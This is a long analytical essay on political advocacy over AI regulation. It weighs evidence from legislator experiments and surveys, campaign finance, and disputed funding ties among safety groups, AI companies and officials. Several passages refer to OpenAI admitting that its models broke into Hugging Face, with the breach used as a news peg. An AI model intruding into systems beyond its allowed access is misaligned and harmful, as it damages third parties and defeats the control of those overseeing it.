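Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, staff and investors, and both were preparing to go public in 2026. Critics therefore ask whether Anthropic pays for safety campaigns because strict rules would hurt its rivals more, or because a reputation for caution helps sell its products. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors on both sides, and describes all of it as an attempt to elect people who will advance the donors' preferred policies.

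The state laws that Wiener and Bores wrote put most duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, so the criticism that regulation protects established companies from new ones doesn't fit them very well. The worry about reputation is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic could gain from being known as the company that asks for rules even if none pass.

Anthropic says its $40 million may not be used on elections. This is a real restriction, but if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's staff, research and issue advertising, the nonprofit can spend other donors' gifts on campaigns. The restriction may even allow more campaigning, because election work can't be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, and a group that spends $40 million on other things can spend more on elections without breaking that rule.

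Public First Action's spokesman told The New Republic, in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, that the subject was too important to let "a few billionaires decide the future of AI". This criticizes Leading the Future's donors but doesn't explain why a group whose largest donor is a company would be independent of that company. Carson gave a better answer when he said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had also donated, which he could support by publishing the amounts.

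Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, which campaigns for limits on political money, would prefer that none of these super PACs existed. As long as they do, he is glad that some of the money supports regulation. His argument is about balance, so it can be right even if Anthropic's motives are selfish.

The best test of Public First's independence would be a bill that Anthropic opposes but that fits the group's stated principles. In 2024, before Public First existed, Anthropic got Wiener to weaken SB 1047. If the company asks for similar cuts to a federal bill in 2027, Public First will have to decide whether to spend money defending the original text.

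## Experiments and surveys with legislators

Experiments can give better evidence than election filings of what a political message changes, because researchers randomly assign legislators to groups that receive different messages. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in party, interests and workload, so any later difference in their behavior probably comes from the message.

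### Six emails about AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether stories get policymakers' attention as well as expert information does, even on a technical subject. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, the two researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices.

Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The email told a story about AI, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, or "frames", one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics. One competition story described the growing rivalry between the US and China, and an ethics story described the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Schiff and Schiff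 explained in an article for the London School of Economics that all the emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

The researchers recorded who clicked on the links, signed up for the webinar and attended it. They had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick the best-looking result afterwards. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent, but the researchers treat the two as equally effective. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to stories, a difference of six.

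Legislators of both parties engaged with the ethics emails as much as with the competition emails. Offices engaged more in better-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet passed AI laws. The experiment did not randomize these two factors, so their links to engagement are only correlations.

AI was among the least familiar problems for state legislators in 2021, yet a story about one man's arrest attracted as much interest from them as a fact sheet. This result fits poorly with Haas's account, in which officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem look for experts to interpret it. It fits Kingdon's account better, because a story can persuade an official that there is a problem before anyone discusses solutions.

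### Why a click is not a vote

Schiff and Schiff wrote that stories were "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but they measured attention, such as clicks and webinar attendance, rather than persuasion. The clicks may have come from aides or from legislators who disagreed with the message, and someone who attended the webinar might still have voted against AI bills.

The control email's link led to a page about the think tank, so it also offered less to a reader interested in AI. Some of the 28 and 34 per cent increases may therefore come from linking to AI material at all, whatever its style. This doesn't affect the comparison between stories and expert information, because both provided AI material.

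Neither frame was about catastrophic risk, so the result doesn't show that a story about losing control of AI would work as well. A safety group would also usually tell someone else's story, or an imaginary one. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* suggests that policymakers may find a second-hand story inauthentic and engage with it less. But Robert Williams's story was also second-hand and still worked, so the evidence is mixed.

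State legislators now hear about AI much more often than they did in 2021. The *State AI Policy Toolkit* from ALEC, a group that promotes limited government to state lawmakers, calls AI the dominant technology issue in state policy debates. An email from a think tank now competes for attention with toolkits, company lobbyists and constituents' letters. The Schiffs found more engagement in states without AI laws, and fewer such states remain. But legislators also have more reason to care about AI, so the same emails might get more or less engagement today.

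### Briefings that changed legislators' positions

For his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Adam Zelizer measured an outcome closer to a vote while working as an intern for a bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. He did not name the state, but later told the Niskanen Center that it was in the South.

Zelizer prepared short research reports on 16 veterans' bills. For each of 76 legislators, he drew four of the bills at random and explained them in a private meeting. He then counted how often legislators cosponsored the bills, or publicly added their names in support. This let him compare 304 pairs of a legislator and a bill with a briefing to 912 pairs without one.

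| | Briefed | Not briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosponsored | 41 | 74 |
| Did not cosponsor | 263 | 838 |
| Cosponsorship rate | 13.5% | 8.1% |

The difference is 5.4 percentage points, an increase of more than 60 per cent on the lower rate. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if Zelizer repeated the experiment, follows from the counts:

√(0.135 × 0.865 / 304 + 0.081 × 0.919 / 912) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

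The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 9.6 points. Briefings therefore probably helped, but the effect could have been quite small or nearly twice the estimate.

The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more, slightly above the 5.4 points Zelizer found. This threshold follows the convention that a study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error. If that 5.4-point estimate is the true effect, an experiment like this would miss it about three times in ten. When Zelizer allowed for differences between bills and between legislators, his estimate fell to 5.0 points and its standard error to 1.7, which lowered the smallest effect he could reliably detect to just under 5 points.

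Legislators cosponsored the briefed bills 41 times, but at the unbriefed rate they would have done so about 25 times anyway. The 76 meetings therefore produced about 16 extra cosponsorships, or one for every five meetings, which is a good result for an intern with one-page reports.

One bill had a serious drafting error, which the briefers pointed out. Briefed legislators were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it, even though its sponsor had corrected the error before the vote. This is only one bill, but it suggests that legislators responded to the content of the briefings, not just to the visit.

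Zelizer also found that legislators learn from each other. Across this experiment and a repeat the following year, legislators who shared an office with a briefed colleague changed their positions almost 80 per cent as much as if they had been briefed themselves. In a separate experiment, a bipartisan group of new legislators discussed randomly chosen bills, and support for those bills rose most among members of the party that hadn't sponsored them. A nonprofit that briefs one respected member may therefore reach several others who wouldn't appear in records of its own meetings.

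These experiments involved bills that hardly anyone opposed. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and no committee specialised in veterans' issues, so Zelizer was often the best source a legislator had. A legislator deciding on a frontier AI bill hears from companies, trade groups, nonprofits and sometimes the governor, so one more briefing would probably matter less. Briefings also had their largest effects on legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, so they may do less to win over opponents.

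### Lobbyists' briefings and advocacy groups' tallies

Zelizer worked for a group of legislators, whereas most AI safety groups approach legislatures from outside. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports four later experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, which found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions.

Legislators may trust their own staff more than someone who wants a particular vote. They may also have already known these lobbyists' arguments, or the effect may have been too small to detect. But the contrast suggests a researcher hired by a legislator's office has a better chance of influencing bills than the same researcher visiting on behalf of a nonprofit. The lobbying experiments are the closer comparison for a group like ControlAI.

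Advocacy groups usually judge their briefings by counting the politicians who supported them afterwards. By this method, Zelizer's group could have claimed 41 cosponsorships, although the briefings caused about 16. His case is also unusually favourable, because he chose the bills at random and every legislator he approached agreed to meet him.

An advocacy group meets only the politicians who accept its invitation, and they are more likely to be sympathetic already. Suppose that 100 of a legislature's 1,000 members privately agree with the group. It invites all 1,000 members, and 60 of the sympathisers and 60 of the other 900 come to a meeting. All 60 sympathisers sign the group's statement, and the meetings persuade 6 of the others to sign. The group can truthfully report that 55 per cent of the politicians it met signed, although it changed the minds of only 5 per cent.

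Getting sympathisers to declare their support is useful even if it persuades no one, because a minister who sees 66 names may act differently. But a campaign can only do this until its sympathisers have all signed. ControlAI's figure of 48.5 per cent counts only politicians who hadn't declared support before the meeting. This reduces the risk of counting existing sympathisers as persuaded but doesn't remove it, because people can agree with a campaign before they say so.

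*Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review by the advocacy organisation 50CAN, recommends control groups for this reason. A campaign planning to contact 400 legislators in a year could create one without refusing anyone a meeting, by randomly choosing 200 to invite in the spring and inviting the other 200 in the autumn. In the summer, it would compare how many in each group had signed, counting everyone invited in the spring, including those who refused to meet. If 5 per cent of the autumn group had signed on their own, the campaign could reliably detect a rise to about 13 per cent in the spring group. If a fifth of those invited accepted a meeting and the campaign persuaded half of them, the rise would be large enough to detect.

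### How AI becomes a party issue

Whether a briefing works may also depend on whether a legislator already knows which side their party is on. In December 2021, the Schiffs and the political scientist Robin Jacobson followed up the email experiment with a survey. They contacted 7,355 legislators and received responses from 129, who represented 44 states (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026, *How New Issues Become Polarized*).

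Both parties seemed worried about AI. Overall, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. The parties disagreed more about how to regulate and about particular uses.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
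| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. This suggests that a technical institute could divide American state legislators too, although safety groups have often found an institute easier to obtain than a law. Forty-five per cent of those surveyed supported requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no clear difference between the parties.

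The response rate was under 2 per cent, and legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65 per cent of respondents but 54 per cent of all state legislators. Nobody from California took part, so the survey missed the legislature that later passed SB 53.

The sample of about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans is also too small to show that the parties agreed. If all of them answered the privacy question, the 9-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points. Democrats could have been as much as 26 points more supportive than Republicans, or Republicans could have been up to about 8 points more supportive than Democrats. The large differences over police and weapons are much more reliable.

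Jacobson and colleagues studied four AI measures that became law to see what happened when legislators had to vote. One was a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. Encode's founder had begun her activism by opposing similar tools in California. The bill's supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and some Republicans objected. The sponsor, also a Republican, then emphasised that nobody could see how the software weighed its evidence. Legislators dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the transparency rules, and passed the bill unanimously.

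The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, played a central part in writing and amending that law, so an expert community can't take much credit for it. Bail insurers lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which gave them a financial reason to want stricter rules for the software. Companies whose business AI threatens can be useful allies for advocates of regulation, at least for a while.

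Agreement between parties can end when a bill adds requirements, as it did in Illinois. In 2019 legislators from both parties voted to require employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race, and a small group of Republicans voted against it.

In 2021 Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance, which every Republican opposed. Insurers testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, but no academics did. In 2022 six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped. This would fit the survey, in which both parties were equally willing to consult academics on specific AI questions. But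 the 2022 bill also mostly restricted public bodies and had poorly organised industry opponents, and either difference could also explain the Republican votes.

Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the policy area in which a proposal will meet least resistance. The Colorado facial recognition bill covered schools as well as policing, which made the debate less like an ordinary fight over crime. ControlAI's attempt to put a shutdown power into a British cybersecurity bill looks like the same tactic. The four cases can't show how often the tactic works, because all of them became law and failed bills might have used it just as much.

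The researchers think opportunities for cooperation have narrowed since 2022, as companies have lobbied more systematically and proposals have become more demanding. Their findings suggest that a nonprofit can keep both parties' support by asking for transparency and avoiding subjects the parties already fight over. But the resulting law may change little. Democrats in Illinois worried about this, and one warned that notifying applicants could make biased hiring software look acceptable.

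### Whether public attention reaches politicians

People who run public campaigns assume that politicians notice what the public says about AI. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this with about five million tweets about AI from the public and messages from members of the two Congresses that sat from 2017 to early 2021. He sorted the messages by whether they discussed the economic, geopolitical or ethical side of AI. He used statistical models of changes over time to check whether the public's tweets helped predict what members of Congress said later.

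Public discussion of AI in general seemed to influence how much attention Congress paid to it. When Schiff separated the discussion by frame, however, only discussion of the economy seemed to have this effect. More public discussion of ethics didn't lead to more attention to ethics in Congress. In the email experiment, legislators did engage with ethical arguments sent directly to them, so the obstacle may be getting such arguments in front of politicians.

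Even if tweets about AI come before statements by members of Congress, that doesn't prove the tweets influenced them. A news story about AI and jobs might prompt thousands of tweets in an afternoon and a senator's statement the following week, even if the senator never looked at the tweets. Twitter users also weren't typical voters, and members of Congress can talk about AI without acting on it.

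*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) describes a field experiment in which most of the state legislators didn't care about learning what the public thought. Another poll showing support for AI rules may therefore have little effect unless someone makes sure that legislators see it and have a reason to care, such as a close election.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that a good story is enough. It compared a factual climate report with letters an AI system had written in the voice of someone living in the future. Among 1,654 people, the letters didn't increase support for climate policy. For one kind of letter, the estimated effect was −0.01 on a seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18), so any benefit was probably very small. The subject was climate and the readers weren't legislators,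 but the study measured support for policy, which the AI email experiment did not.

Researchers have begun testing what legislators want from AI laws. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2025 conference paper on a conjoint experiment about AI governance in South Korea's National Assembly. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features, such as the size of a fine or who enforces the rules, vary at random. Their choices show how much each feature matters to them. A nonprofit could use such results to decide which clauses to defend and which to concede, although legislators may choose differently when a company lobbies them about a real bill.

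## Investigations of funding ties

Journalists, companies and political opponents have traced links between AI safety groups, their donors and the officials they advise to try to find out who pays for briefings to legislators and whether several groups plan them together. Experiments can show whether a briefing changes a legislator's position, but not who funded or planned it.

### How link-tracing works

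Most investigators start with the grant lists that funders publish, then check tax returns. An American private foundation must list every grant it makes, while a public charity can withhold its donors' names, so a grant is usually easier to find in the giver's return than in the recipient's. The returns come late, since a charity that uses the calendar year can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027.

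Staff pages, LinkedIn and conference programmes show people's career histories, and therefore who could have known whom. Private messages are much better evidence because they can show what people agreed to do and when. Outsiders see these messages only if somebody leaks them or a party to a lawsuit obtains them by subpoena.

Investigators use these records to support three claims, and often treat proof of one as proof of all:

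- Two groups share a funder. A grant list or tax return can prove this.
- The groups coordinated. This takes messages, a joint plan or testimony from someone involved.
- Their coordination changed policy. This takes process tracing.

A shared funder is weak evidence of coordination in a field with one dominant donor. If a funder supports 70 of a country's 100 safety groups, two groups picked at random have a 49 per cent chance of both receiving its money, even if none of the groups have ever spoken to each other. Coordination is also weak evidence of an effect on policy, because many joint campaigns fail. If there is a 50 per cent chance that two groups coordinated, and a 20 per cent chance that any coordination changed a law, there is a 10 per cent chance that both happened, however well documented the grant is.

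### Who pays for expertise in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit founded the year before. Horizon recruits people who know about emerging technology, trains them in how government works, and pays them while they work in a host office, usually for a year or two. The host office interviews candidates and chooses its fellows.

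Politico established who paid the fellows and that some of them worked for offices involved in negotiating AI rules. Critics feared that the fellows would shift Congress's attention from present harms to distant catastrophes, which might also suit the leading AI companies. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and lets their hosts direct the fellows' work. Open Philanthropy, which had earlier run a similar fellowship, wanted to bring more technical expertise into government.

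The reporting proved the funding but included no message in which Horizon or its funder told a fellow what to recommend. A funder may not need to give such instructions if the people it attracts already share its concerns. To measure the effect on policy, a researcher could compare offices that got a fellow with offices that made an offer to a fellow who went elsewhere. If the offices with fellows then sponsored more bills on catastrophic risk, the fellows probably made a difference.

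Politico came closer to showing an effect on policy that December. It reported, citing a recording of an internal meeting, that the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirements for the most powerful models. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The recording is good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but not that Open Philanthropy asked it to. RAND's president had recently worked in Biden's White House, so officials might well have consulted him without the funding.

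Politico also found that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These companies had a direct commercial interest in the bills. Otherwise, the evidence was the same as in Horizon's case. The funders were known, but there were no known instructions from them to the fellows, so if this evidence proves undue influence in one case, it also does in the other.

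Congress relies on outside fellows partly because Republicans abolished its own source of advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, in the 1990s. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Transformer and Horizon have the same main funder. Since 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has built up a technology team of more than 100 people. Members can also take a technologist from TechCongress, while the Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff and Stanford runs a yearly boot camp.

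The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. A new one would probably cost about $100 million a year. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer, though not all of it concerned AI. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, sees private fellowships as broadly positive but asked why Congress relies on outsiders "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". With a new office, Congress would pay the experts, although many of them would still come from AI companies and safety nonprofits.

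### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to seek private messages of a kind journalists seldom get. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was suing the company over its conversion from a nonprofit into a business. NBC News reported that October that OpenAI's lawyers had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

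Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy brought OpenAI's subpoena to his home at dinner time. It demanded his private messages about SB 53, the California bill Encode was sponsoring, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and other groups he had talked to about its restructuring.

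Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case. He said the company wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they had coordinated with Musk. The question was reasonable because there was a distant funding link. Musk had paid for FLI's early research grants, and FLI later gave money to Encode.

OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without demanding messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great. Calvin and Johnston denied taking money from Musk. Calvin said Encode refused to hand over its messages and OpenAI did not pursue the matter. When the dispute became public in October 2025, OpenAI had published no evidence that Musk was directing either group.

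Recipients of the subpoenas accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics, a claim that also needs proof. The subpoenas arrived while legislators were debating SB 53, which is consistent with intimidation, but the schedule of Musk's lawsuit could also explain the timing. The subpoenas did not stop the bill, which the governor signed in September. Legal fees and the risk of exposing private contacts may still have made small groups more cautious, whatever OpenAI intended.

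### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published Pacing the Frontier (2026), a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories worried that AI systems might soon do most AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control.

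The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. One copy of the statement lists 1,171 names. The blogger Zvi counted 1,224 a day after the statement's release, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and later reports gave 1,300.

Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the statement and didn't hide their role. *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, named both on the day the statement came out. OpenAI and Anthropic each responded with a post accepting that the world might need to slow AI development at some point.

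It is unclear whether the open letter's organisers changed anyone's mind, although any such letter requires someone to write it and collect signatures. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories' comments suggest that many already had their own views. Achiam signed without knowing what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

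### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His account was new and had almost no followers, but his thread got more than 170 million views.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, drew attention to the order of events. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon at 7.46 p.m., 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Within about 15 minutes, three prominent advocates had shared it: Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. *Follow the Power*, a commentary by amuse that supports Sacks, says he is making the modest claim that the message spread through an existing advocacy network, not alleging a hidden plot.

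Coxon's account largely supports the modest claim. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said he decided alone to leave and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his message. It is also normal for a newspaper with an exclusive interview to publish it within minutes of the announcement.

His other statements are harder to reconcile. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon answered, "Not at all." The news site Pirate Wires later obtained an email sent that day in which the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence tried to book an interview for him. Two people with knowledge of the arrangement said the firm was working with him. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered the site's questions, according to RedState's *AI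 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026).

Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he hadn't worked with any organisations to promote the announcement before posting it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. Althouse (2026), in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, pointed out that this denial depends heavily on the words "organizations" and "before". It may be true, but if Pirate Wires' sources are right, the answer he gave Baier was at best misleading.

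According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, DEY. has worked for Eliezer Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, but also for Timnit Gebru, one of the safety movement's harshest critics. Its client list therefore doesn't show which side the firm is on.

Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. The foundation's tax return for that year should confirm or refute this. Even if he did receive it, he then spent about three years helping to build more capable models, and kept doing so after a friend argued that the work was dangerous, which is odd behaviour for an activist planted in the industry. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Goertzel called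 the resignation part of an orchestrated media strategy but thought Coxon's fear was sincere.

There is good evidence that people in AI safety helped Coxon to publicise his resignation, but no evidence that they got him to resign. His effect on policy is less certain, although Senator Bernie Sanders cited him when inviting colleagues to a briefing.

### Checking the claim of a coordinated network

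The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the most detailed case that effective altruists had used the Hugging Face breach, the employees' statement and Coxon's resignation in a premeditated effort to win support for a slowdown. Its evidence is mainly grants, former jobs, accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, and researchers' marriages and past relationships. Several of these links look weaker when compared with other records.

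| Claim in The Stanford Review | What other records show |
|---|---|
| The employees called on the government to slow AI development | They asked for tools that would make pacing possible and proposed no slower pace |
| Ted Lieu was the first member of Congress to draft a bill in response to the breach | The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| Jaan Tallinn founded FLI and leads it | He is one of five co-founders; in 2025 Max Tegmark was its president and Anthony Aguirre its executive director |
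| Lieu and Jay Obernolte accepted donations from Anthropic | US law bars companies from giving to candidates, so the money must have come from employees or a political committee |
| FTX gave $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, where Guidelight's Page Hedley worked | Hedley worked there in 2024 and 2025, after FTX had collapsed |

Unless Tallinn has taken over FLI since 2025, the newspaper mistook a co-founder for the leader. The error matters because it makes two of Encode's funders, FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both seem to be Tallinn's. FLI also has a large fortune that came mostly from a gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and not from Tallinn.

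The newspaper is also selective about the careers of Guidelight's leaders, Hedley and Steven Adler. It connects them to effective altruism through past jobs and donations but doesn't mention that both used to work at OpenAI, even though former colleagues are an obvious way to reach employees of AI companies. It also presents Obernolte's money from Anthropic as suspicious without mentioning that Leading the Future, the network funded by Anthropic's opponents, had supported him too.

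Some of the groups do share funders. According to amuse, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project in 2025. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. But amuse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic's allies support organisations warning about AI. An "ally" might be an investor, a former employee or someone who merely agrees with the company, and only the investor clearly gains if Anthropic's value rises.

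METR is the strongest example of such a conflict. Moskovitz's philanthropy supports METR, which tests Anthropic's models, and a nonprofit connected to him holds Anthropic shares. A favourable review could therefore raise the value of those shares. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the stake may be as much as 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, or over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Protos did not verify the original allegation.

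Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said his organisation had not received them. METR refuses money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models for testing. These replies deal with personal profit, but a foundation can also have an interest in the value of its shares. To show that the conflict affected METR's work, critics would need evidence that METR treats Anthropic more gently than other companies. A second evaluator could check this by repeating METR's tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

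The Center for AI Safety's criticism of Anthropic counts against the theory that Moskovitz's money serves the company. Good Ventures supplied most of the center's listed grants in 2023 and 2024. Yet on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center published a statement called "MisAnthropic". In it, the center accused the company of abandoning its safety commitments and weakening proposed laws, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*.

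Other investigations found undisclosed ties that supporters and voters had reason to care about. In spring 2026 The Dossier reported that staff of the Center for AI Safety had founded Humans First, a group that tried to win conservatives over to AI safety. According to The Dossier, NBC News confirmed the connection. The Dossier complained that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism paid the NBC reporter's salary. Wilcox (2026) notes in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* that Moskovitz helps fund that center. News outlets should tell readers about such funding, but the reporter here confirmed a story that embarrassed a group with the same donor.

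The best evidence of influence on legislation concerns ControlAI. It drafted the British bill to ban superintelligence and consulted on the similar American bill from Sanders and Greg Casar, Time reported. Ji (2026) at first claimed in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* that ControlAI had drafted both bills, then published a correction. Neither sponsor's press material mentioned ControlAI's role, although Alex Sobel thanked it in the House of Commons. ControlAI probably influenced the American bill too, but neither bill had become law.

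### The administration's attacks on effective altruism

By mid-September, Trump officials were attacking effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, another Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics saw the campaign as a way to discredit worries about AI before they led to laws. That is plausible because officials openly oppose regulation, but it is again a claim about motive.

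Effective altruists are an easy political target because most of them lean left (70 per cent in a 2024 survey). But Trump's officials were also responding to concerns that had spread well beyond the movement. In a Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a similar argument about METR. It objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither fact helps establish whether METR's account of the Hugging Face breach is accurate. Comparing that account with OpenAI's logs would be a better check.

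### The same test for industry

Sacks and Musk both publicised The Dossier's story about Humans First, and Sacks's post received more than 21 million views. Musk runs an AI company. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest. Quick support from people with a stake in the issue does not prove that either Coxon's thread or The Dossier's article was a coordinated operation.

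The same questions apply to Leading the Future as to the safety groups. Filings show who funded its main committee, and its super PACs clearly coordinate with each other, but whether they changed policy is as uncertain as it is for Public First. The best-documented change to an AI bill by an outside organisation, the 2024 amendments to SB 1047 that Anthropic requested, also came from a company.

### What disclosure would settle

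Guidelight and Encode could publish the first draft of "Pacing the Frontier" and their first invitations to sign it. If these date from before 21 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the breach, the organisers can't have started the statement in response to that announcement. Coxon and DEY. could say when they first spoke and who paid the firm. The time stamps in Coxon's group chat would show whether its members planned the publicity before he posted. They could all do this without publishing private conversations in full.

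Settling the dispute over METR requires knowing which nonprofit holds Moskovitz's Anthropic shares and whether that nonprofit gives money to METR. According to Protos, Good Ventures' latest tax return lists $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't name Anthropic, because it groups private investments together. METR could also disclose which of its donors own shares in the companies it tests. Public First Action and Build American AI, the nonprofits allied with the rival super PACs, could disclose their donors too.

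These disclosures would show who paid and who coordinated, but it would still be hard to prove an effect on policy without records of what legislators heard. British ministers publish their meetings with outside organisations, but members of the US Congress are not required to. If they published their meetings and saved dated drafts of their AI bills, historians could check whether a clause changed after a visit from a nonprofit or company.
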